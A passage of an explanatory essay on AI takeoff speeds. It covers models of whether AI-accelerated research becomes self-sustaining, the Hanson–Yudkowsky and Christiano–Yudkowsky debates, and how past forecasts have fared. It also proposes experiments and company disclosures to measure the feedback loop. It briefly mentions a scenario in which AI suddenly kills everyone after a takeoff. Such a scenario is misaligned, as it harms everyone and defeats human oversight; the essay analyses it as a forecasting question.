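None of this shows how much faster AI itself is improving, because the work that people still do can slow down the rest. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers produce code faster than people can review it and staff have more ideas than they can pursue. But AI still seems to have sped up the company's progress somewhat, since METR's November report attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI.

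### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a company had a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × research gained per point of ability × points of ability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. The missing quantity is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point. For the product to exceed 1, that increase has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

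Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If AI made Anthropic's researchers 4 times as productive over those 16 points, as its staff survey suggests, each point was worth

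ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 48 percent more productive. But when the returns to research are 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, so progress would slow down without more people or chips. To meet the condition over the whole period, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

The comparison is sensitive to two of its inputs. The first is the growth of efficiency, which Ho now puts at tenfold a year for all stages of training. That rate would raise the returns to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent, so the feedback would already be strong enough. The second is the survey, which asked how much more people produced. Research also depends on experiments. If labor has a weight of one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and the supply of experiments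 stays fixed, making researchers 4 times as productive gives only about 1.6 times as much research.

| Assumption | Gain needed per index point | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Labor is one third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% |

The estimate of 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and AI's contribution has probably been growing. If AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17 percent per point, enough to meet the original condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it could soon sustain itself. Because the answer changes so much with reasonable assumptions, their calculation is more useful for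 identifying the conditions for self-sustaining feedback than for determining whether they have been met.

Their condition also leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pay for more chips. This loop could speed up progress even if better software couldn't do so alone, though it depends on how fast the industry can build chips and power plants.

### Why automating more tasks isn't enough

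Most economic models of AI research assume that enough mediocre researchers can do the work of a great one. Karthik Tadepalli rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He points out that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them.

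AI progress helps research by increasing "capability", the share of research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency", how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to grow fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. With Tadepalli's main estimate of how easily one task can replace another, unlimited AI labor could raise research effort only about sixfold while people still had to do half of the tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips are divided among more tasks, and total AI labor doesn't grow.

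Each condition is a kind of return to research, which has to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its yearly growth by the growth of research labor, both as continuous rates:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The first number means that each year the same computing power does about 2.5 times as much work as the year before. It is based mainly on the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

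Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. These have grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's own tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

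Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent range is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

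He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations.

The capability estimate may be too high. METR's tasks mostly have clear answers, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at work without clear answers. An AI could have a time horizon of many hours on METR's tasks and still be unable to do much of that work. But a moderate error wouldn't change the main result, because the returns for capability would have to be more than two thirds lower than estimated for that condition to fail.

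More importantly, the model can't represent the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind, in which better ideas make it possible to solve problems that more labor wouldn't. If an AI became better than any person at choosing what to research, this would appear in the model only as extra efficiency on that task.

It also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles. Including it would also change the efficiency estimate, because some past progress came from running more experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's research effort grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year when they counted both labor and experimental compute. Using that figure instead of 0.86 would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, and progress would slow even before a fixed supply of chips limited experiments.

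## How forecasts from theory and from trends have fared

Modest changes to the inputs of Tadepalli's model can make it produce a slowdown instead of an explosion. Anyone forecasting a takeoff therefore has to decide how much to trust arguments about causes and how much to trust measurements of past progress. Forecasters have used both methods long enough for us to check some of their results. Since 2020, most have underestimated AI progress, and none of their correct forecasts was about the takeoff itself.

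### The 2008 dispute over method

At a conference in Oxford before their 2008 debate, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky later admitted, in a post collected in their book, that this had never occurred to him. He thought he could use his theory to predict that progress should speed up at some point, but not by how much.

Hanson based his own forecast on history. He counted animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four jumps to faster growth, and inferred that another jump was likely within about a century. The economy would then double every week to month. He gave the pattern a one-in-four to one-in-two chance of failing.

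In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson explained why he trusted this kind of reasoning. An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and leaves out others. You need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but you need its size and weight to pack it in a toolbox. Hanson took his abstractions from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them against data for decades.

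*Test Near, Apply Far* turns this into a rule for forecasters. New theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. An astronomer who explains the voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Hanson still holds this view, and in *Vet Abstractions* he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they use untested abstractions.

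Yudkowsky thought an AI that redesigns itself was too unlike farming or industry for this to work. In *The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier dialogue, one of his characters points out that someone who has watched many people sleep can predict that the next person will sleep about eight hours, but should be less sure how long a cat will sleep.

He preferred to reason from causes. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, or because we know what its poison does to nerves and muscles. If we know how the poison works, we can make the prediction even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock.

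*The Weak Inside View* explains when Yudkowsky thought each method works. Engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they understood every part precisely. Someone planning an ordinary software project does better to ask how long similar projects took, which forecasters call taking the outside view. But if the causes behind a trend are about to change, Yudkowsky thought the best anyone can do is reason about those causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side. He therefore expected much faster minds to speed up improvements in computer chips, whatever the past trend.

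He also argued that past data often fit several theories at once. The history of chips fits a theory in which computing power grows simply with time, and another in which it depends on how much thinking researchers do. More of the same data can't show which is right, just as watching more apples fall can't show whether Newton's theory or Einstein's is right. The two theories of chip progress give different predictions only for what happens when the researchers get faster.

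Hanson compared forecasts of a fast takeoff to start-up business plans in which sales stay flat and then soar. He wrote that the founders usually have a coherent story, but very few million-dollar investments return billions. Yudkowsky answered that companies like Google do exist. Both are right, since a low success rate justifies low odds but doesn't rule out success.

Each method also has a problem that its defender didn't solve. Yudkowsky asked Hanson which abstractions, tested before humans existed, could have predicted humans. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence. Yudkowsky gave no reliable way to recognize a truly new case in advance. A character in his dialogue objects that any software manager could claim to have a project as different from the others as a cat is from a human. The only reply given is that such managers would be fools. Yudkowsky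 also couldn't think of a past case in which the two methods had conflicted and one had done better.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did give odds on one question, whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent, and Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10 percent. These odds are hard to test because, if it never happens, the result favors Hanson only slightly. Using 99 percent and 90 percent as their chances that it won't happen, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, or about a seventh of a bit of evidence.

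### Who foresaw today's AI

In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong searched the book for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, the contributor asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Audit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc's hand-entered knowledge a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
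| Would computer copies of human brains come before designed AI? | Probably not | Slightly more likely than not | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less than people assume | Yes | Unclear |
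| Would progress come from a few large insights? | Yes | No, mostly from many small ones | Unclear |

The audit concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall.

The item on computing power matters most to the question of insight versus accumulation. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Someone who believed this would not have expected companies to spend billions of dollars on chips. A commenter defending him imagined sending either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008, and suggested that people with the papers would have got quite far on the computers they had.

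We can't run that experiment, but the measurements we have favor Hanson. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute improved language models more than better algorithms did between 2012 and 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the most valuable idea of the period, the Transformer, gave most of its benefit only in very large training runs. Yudkowsky was right that ideas could be very valuable, but wrong that they would remove the need for large amounts of computing power.

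Christiano disagreed with the audit about sharing and sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard what the old one learned. The audit had counted adapting a language model to handle images, or averaging two related models, as sharing. Another commenter pointed out that averaging works only for models that began their training in the same way.

Research ideas spread much more easily than learned knowledge. An improvement to the Transformer can help with speech and images as well as text, and rival companies can use it too. This counts against foom, because a project whose discoveries leak out will find it harder to get far ahead of its rivals.

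AlphaGo Zero is evidence for Yudkowsky's view on human knowledge, and language models are evidence for Hanson's. Christiano thought Hanson was ahead, since the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating people. The question about insights was harder to score, and readers disagreed about which theory the outcome supported. The audit cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. A commenter replied that the central idea of the Transformer was very simple, and that most of the difference between the two models came from computing power.

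Christiano considered only two broad points clear: Yudkowsky had been right that AI would be general and might come soon, and Hanson had been right that computing power and large investments would be important.

The audit covers only one debate. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* looks at more of Yudkowsky's career and finds a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage. Its author later said the post should have either argued more explicitly for its conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or left that conclusion out. A poor record is a reason to discount his confidence, but it isn't evidence of a specific mistake in his argument about takeoff.

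Yudkowsky had also named some outcomes that would count against him. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he described an AI that does many tasks well, possibly using huge amounts of hardware, and gets better because its programmers keep improving it. This description fits today's language models well. He thought such an AI might rise fairly smoothly to average human ability, but called this less likely than his main scenario and said it would count against him "to some degree".

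He was firmer that, under his theory, programmers could not push such a system smoothly past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion. That prediction is still unresolved, and it is one of his few predictions whose failure would clearly refute his theory.

### Smooth trends and sudden breaks

Christiano, who argued the gradualist side in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky in 2021, said that useful technologies nearly always have slightly worse versions that come first. He reasoned that if AI is going to transform the economy in a year, something less capable should transform it more slowly beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that no slightly less destructive bomb came before nuclear weapons, and that the Wright brothers didn't succeed by giving an earlier airplane longer wings.

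They also disagreed about whether chimpanzees are a good comparison for AI. Christiano pointed out that natural selection hadn't favored skill with technology in chimpanzees, so one small change could bring a large gain that had long been available. He expected AI companies to find such gains early, because they are always trying to make their systems useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to hire a sales team, and whose sales jump from almost nothing to millions when it finally hires one. Yudkowsky accepted that deliberate training for general ability would change the path somewhat, but saw no reason to think it would create a long, convenient stage of almost-human AI.

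His other argument was that progress can be smooth on a graph and sudden in its effects. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, researchers would publish a minor paper when it rose from 5 to 15, but society would change completely when it rose from 66 to about 200.

The blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 as a real example. He said it roughly followed the existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, but nobody could have used that trend to predict which new skills it would have. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred. He was skeptical that Yudkowsky's view had much content if Yudkowsky couldn't name a measure.

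In a follow-up discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested starting from how often new technologies cause sudden jumps. If one in 20 does, a forecaster should start at 5 percent for AI and change that figure only for a good reason. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that people already know general intelligence can transform the world, because humans did it. He compared Shah's approach to looking for a particular book in a bookstore and worrying that most stores don't sell books. Shah didn't see why human intelligence should differ in kind from what neural networks already do. If it doesn't, 5 percent is a sensible starting point.

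Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in these discussions, objected to Yudkowsky's method. Deep scientific theories usually earn trust by making surprising predictions that turn out to be right, and Ngo asked which ones Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had made. Yudkowsky compared himself to a physicist who rejects a perpetual-motion machine without having to find the faulty part. But physicists can do that because conservation of energy has passed an enormous number of tests. No theory of intelligence has a comparable record, so Ngo's objection seems fair.

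Christiano expected steady growth throughout, while Yudkowsky expected it only until AI suddenly killed everyone, so their theories predicted nearly the same data for every year before a takeoff. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Christiano's slow takeoff would come first fell by about 4 percentage points after their debate, to 69 percent. Some forecasters apparently found Yudkowsky persuasive, but they had no new evidence about AI.

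### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found something they could bet on, which was how well an AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, high-school students get nine hours over two days to solve six very hard problems. In early 2022, Christiano set out terms for a bet on whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal on that year's problems within the normal time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as usually the sixth.

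In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the main bet. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and former medalists marked OpenAI's. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest, so Christiano's forecast about it held up.

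The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, had asked the same kind of question in a 2022 tournament. The participants included "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, and experts on AI and related risks.

| Forecaster | Chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | below 8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
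| Yudkowsky | above 16% |

Even Yudkowsky thought an AI probably wouldn't win a gold medal. If we take 16 and 8 percent as their forecasts, the result favors him by two to one, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by only about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano had written in advance that losing the bet might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from about 30 to 50 percent. He also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether trends continue, because AI mathematics had hardly any trend to extend. Few people had invested in the problem before 2022, so a surprise there is weaker evidence for surprises in areas where companies already spend billions. Mathematics also needs few experiments, so the result can't show that AI research will speed up as easily.

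### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", contains the most detailed numerical forecast of the period. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, then the year in which somebody could afford that much.

The first part of Cotra's forecast relied on comparisons with biology. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person who lives for a billion seconds, or 32 years, has used about 10²⁴ operations. Simulating all the brains in our evolutionary history would take about 10⁴¹. She gave both figures some weight but gave most to estimates between them, based on how neural networks learn. She then allowed for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

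Yudkowsky answered in a 2021 essay, where he called this kind of forecast a trick that never works. He mainly objected that we can learn little from the brain's computing needs about those of a machine that works differently. In 2008 he had criticized a similar forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 and expected human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers reached that much computing power sooner than Moravec expected, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Yudkowsky thought 2050 was probably too late, though he declined to name a year.

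Cotra based a precise calculation on a very uncertain theory. The two ends of her range differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so her median depended largely on the weight she chose to give each estimate.

We can't score her median until much nearer 2050, but we can already check some of her inputs. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated about eight months for language models. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed for training about 5-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 500-fold. With everything else unchanged, that error makes her dates too late.

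In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. In July 2026, the typical Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. Metaculus uses a different definition, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but 2050 now looks late to most of its forecasters.

Yudkowsky was right to distrust Cotra's date, but her method had an advantage over his because she wrote down her assumptions and other people could find the one that failed. Neither was testing a theory of takeoff. Cotra's model estimates when a transformative AI becomes affordable, and provides little information about how quickly the AI would improve afterward.

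### METR's trend

Forecasters can extend the trend in METR's time horizons without a theory of intelligence. In March 2025 METR reported that these horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have been faster since 2024.

The table compares two simple forecasts with later measurements, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025.

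| Model | Months later | Forecast if horizons double every 7 months | Forecast if they double every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |

The long-run trend was much too slow, and the faster one was also somewhat too slow. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. A cut of that size would bring the 5.3 hours close to the four-month forecast.

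In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, in early 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2028 at the slowest. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend still has to decide which years to include, and that takes some theory about what changed.

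An early takeoff would shorten the doubling time, but so could other changes. In late 2024 companies began training models to reason at length before answering, which could have sped up the trend even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, so the trend became hard to measure just as AI began to take on longer pieces of research.

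### *AI 2027* and the expert panels

*AI 2027*, the scenario Lambert criticized, combined trends with a theory. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended recent progress through 2025 and 2026, then added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

In early 2026, they graded their predictions for 2025. Measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they forecast. For example, they expected AI agents to score 85 percent on a well-known set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 percent. Most of their descriptions of how AI would develop were roughly on schedule.

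If the whole scenario ran at 65 percent speed, the events it placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. But this assumes the feedback loop would be delayed by the same proportion as everything else. The graded predictions mostly cover the years before the loop was supposed to matter, so they test the trend but barely test the theory that automated research leads to an explosion.

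*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but expert panels have mostly predicted slower progress. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when AI would reach certain scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win an Olympiad gold medal. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes about a 25 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave them about 10 percent. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on questions about politics and economics, where assuming that little will change often works well.

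In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a newer panel, concluding from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's long-range forecasts remain cautious. In a survey that spring, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

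The same kinds of forecaster expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, so it may be sensible to move those dates earlier for the next few years. But people can underestimate test scores and still be right that experiments or other obstacles will slow later progress. When the institute checked the 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between people's short-run accuracy and how much long-run danger they expected from AI.

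## How to weigh theory against observation, and what to measure

The fast and gradual views predict much the same data until a takeoff begins, so more years of smooth trends will do little to settle the dispute. Experiments for which the two sides expect different results could help much more, and researchers have begun to propose some.

### How far a smooth trend should move anyone

Suppose someone thinks a fast takeoff and a gradual one are equally likely. Suppose also that two more years of smooth progress are 90 percent likely if the takeoff will be gradual, and 70 percent likely if it will be fast. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) If progress is smooth, Bayes' rule gives

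probability of a gradual takeoff = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

Two years of waiting have provided about a third of a bit of evidence. If researchers instead ran an experiment and got a result four times as likely on the gradual view as on the fast one, that single result would raise the probability of the gradual view from 50 to 80 percent.

| Initial belief in a gradual takeoff | After two smooth years | After a result four times as likely on that view |
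|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% |
| 80% | 84% | 94% |

Five or six smooth periods would provide as much evidence as the one experiment only if each counted independently, and they may not. Someone who expects a sudden break, but only after AI reaches a certain level, would predict smooth progress until then almost as confidently as a gradualist would, so those years might provide almost no evidence about which of them is right.

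A sudden jump would be more informative. Using the same figures, a jump is 10 percent likely on the gradual view and 30 percent likely on the fast one, so seeing one would cut the probability of a gradual takeoff from 50 to 25 percent. But the jump might be the start of the takeoff, so it could come too late to give advance warning.

### What each kind of evidence is for

The Chicago reactor of 1942 shows how a trend can break at a threshold. Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge, tested it by having a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out a little at a time. Yudkowsky describes how the neutron count rose and then leveled off after each pull before the last. An observer with only that record would have expected it to level off again. Before the last pull, Fermi correctly told the room that the count would keep climbing.

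Fermi knew which quantity mattered. As long as each split atom causes fewer than one further split on average (k below 1), the neutron count settles at a level proportional to

1 / (1 − k)

The count is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k reaches 1, the count grows without limit. This is hard to predict from the count alone, but one divided by the count falls in a straight line toward zero as k rises. Anyone who knows the formula can plot that line and see roughly where the threshold is.

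Fermi's team still had to measure k, because the theory didn't give its value. They used a series of smaller test piles and then the large one as it grew.

AI forecasters could divide the work between theory and observation in the same way. They would use theory to identify which quantities matter, such as the returns to research, and to predict what happens outside the observed range, such as when research labor grows a thousandfold. They would use observation to estimate those quantities and to identify theories that make bad predictions. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he hopes only for rough answers.

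The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why a trend with no theory behind it can fail. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but they observed this while the Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. Trends in AI might shift for a similar reason, because they come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

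Theories that nobody has tested have the opposite problem, since it is easy to find several that fit the past. The two theories of chip progress show how far apart such theories can be about the future. If speed doubles every 18 months because of the designers' thinking, and the designers start running on their own chips, Yudkowsky calculates that the next doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. Someone who thinks the trend depends only on the calendar would predict a fourfold gain over the same period. (Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure itself.)

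Comparing AI with similar cases from the past also requires theory, because people have to decide which similarities matter, and they disagree. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, compared AI with the trend in computer chips, and Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry. A participant in an online discussion compared it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true.

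In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its beliefs as growth curves and specify which historical observations would rule them out. Forecasters would then keep every curve that history hadn't ruled out, instead of picking the one that fits best. He expected this to expose hidden assumptions and answer a few yes-or-no questions. He was less hopeful that it would answer other questions, such as how valuable smarter researchers are compared with a thousand times as much computing power. Economists now want to measure something close to this comparison.

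### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research fell on both sides of the threshold. They argued in 2025 that researchers had already learned most of what they could from the existing data, and they proposed experiments instead.

One experiment would isolate the role of training data. Studies of published models can't easily separate better data from better algorithms, because developers usually change both at once. An experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed, as Patel and Han later did with small models. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if most of the gains came from data.

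Another test would be whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn most of what they need from small runs, and a fixed supply of chips would limit their progress less.

Their most direct proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Companies tend to give the most computing power to the people and ideas they expect to succeed, so a comparison without random budgets would confuse the effect of computing power with the effect of talent.

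The budgets would have to differ by a lot. The table compares a team on a reduced budget with the same team on a full one. It uses the formula for research effort from the discussion of computing power, with labor and compute weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research with half the compute | Research with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.83 | 70% | 6% |
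| 1 | 71% | 10% |
| 2 | 73% | 30% |

Some teams are much more productive than others, so it might take hundreds of teams to tell 67 percent from 73, but only a few dozen to tell 2 percent from 30. Few companies, though, would want to take away 99 percent of a good team's computing power for the months the experiment would last.

Cunningham and colleagues also recommend random budgets and accept that the experiment would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of the human researchers. Another advantage of agents is that a company can start hundreds of identical ones, which it can't do with people. But the results would apply only to the kinds of research that current agents can do.

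An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers could help establish how much each input contributes now, but would be less useful for predicting an explosion. In the same formula, doubling the staff multiplies research by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and managers probably couldn't estimate their own progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking about a hundred times the staff would separate the cases better, though no manager has any experience of that.

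METR has measured something similar on a small scale. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement. The agents found some improvements much more cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including the chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the returns to buying more AI thinking currently diminish quickly. This is weak evidence because the agents' results come from a single run, but another point on a capability trend wouldn't have tested the question.

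Experiments with a fixed budget could also help explain why the most valuable past ideas, such as the Transformer, gave most of their benefit in large models. One possibility is that powerful ideas simply need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which ability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 10, ability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms get. The other possibility is that researchers found ideas suited to large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for ideas that help small models, as university laboratories do to some extent.

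The historical record can't separate these explanations, because computing power grew throughout it. But a company could give some teams a small, fixed amount of computing power and see whether they keep finding large improvements. If they did, a software intelligence explosion would look more plausible.

### What AI companies could publish

Other useful measurements need no new experiment, because AI companies already have much of the data. Cunningham and colleagues list items they would like companies to release and think companies could feasibly make public. The table shows the main ones, along with two studies that companies could run.

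| Information | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Research spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems | How fast research effort is growing, and how much each input contributes |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | How much progress depends on large training runs |
| A randomized trial of how much a more capable model helps researchers | How much research a gain in ability adds |
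| Performance of AI systems on real training problems, for a given cost | How much research AI can do without people |

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much is spent on AI systems that do research, although OpenAI has said that its use of coding systems for research is growing very fast.

Spending figures would need careful interpretation because, unless a company divides its budget perfectly, they show only what its managers believe each input contributes. Staff numbers also include people who aren't researchers, unless the company counts researchers separately.

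Cunningham and colleagues want this information mainly to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They say that tracking this strength, and projecting when it might pass 1, is arguably the most important measurement anyone could make of a possible intelligence explosion. It would be the equivalent of Fermi's k, while AI test scores are more like the neutron count.

### The most useful single number

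In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli calculates how much, on average, knowing an input exactly would reduce uncertainty about the outcome of his simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with only 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

The remaining 31 percent depends on combinations of inputs. For example, if efficiency grew at 0.9 a year and research labor at 0.7, returns are about 1.3, which is enough for an explosion if AI is also taking over research tasks fast enough. If labor grew at 1.1 instead, returns are only 0.8.

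Efficiency matters so much because it is usually the bottleneck in his model. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Learning the exact growth rate of METR's time horizons, which forecasters watch closely, would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because the recent rate is already known fairly well and the ability to take on longer tasks is seldom the bottleneck.

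Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency progress, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others:

| What researchers estimated | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed error | 2.7× |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2.5× |
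| Language-model gains that don't depend on the size of the training run | 1.09× |

The efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using only the first of the four estimates, but 0.1 using only the last, which would rule out an explosion. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, so collecting more data on all four wouldn't settle which to use. Forecasters need a theory of whether a company with a fixed stock of chips could still benefit from ideas that help most in large training runs.

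The best of the four is also indirect, because it comes from the prices of a few publicly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, and prices can change for reasons unrelated to efficiency. A company could measure efficiency better by choosing a fixed set of research tasks and recording how much computing power each new model needs to complete them.

Better figures would matter to governments too. Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker who wanted to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency progress. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough. At the top of his range, the cut would have to be about 60 percent. In nearly half of his simulations, no cut would be necessary because the returns are already too low for an explosion.

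However, his model leaves out experimental compute, so the calculation can't show how much forecasters would gain from learning whether thinking can replace experiments. They might gain as much from that as from learning the rate of efficiency progress.

### When the tests are too small or too late

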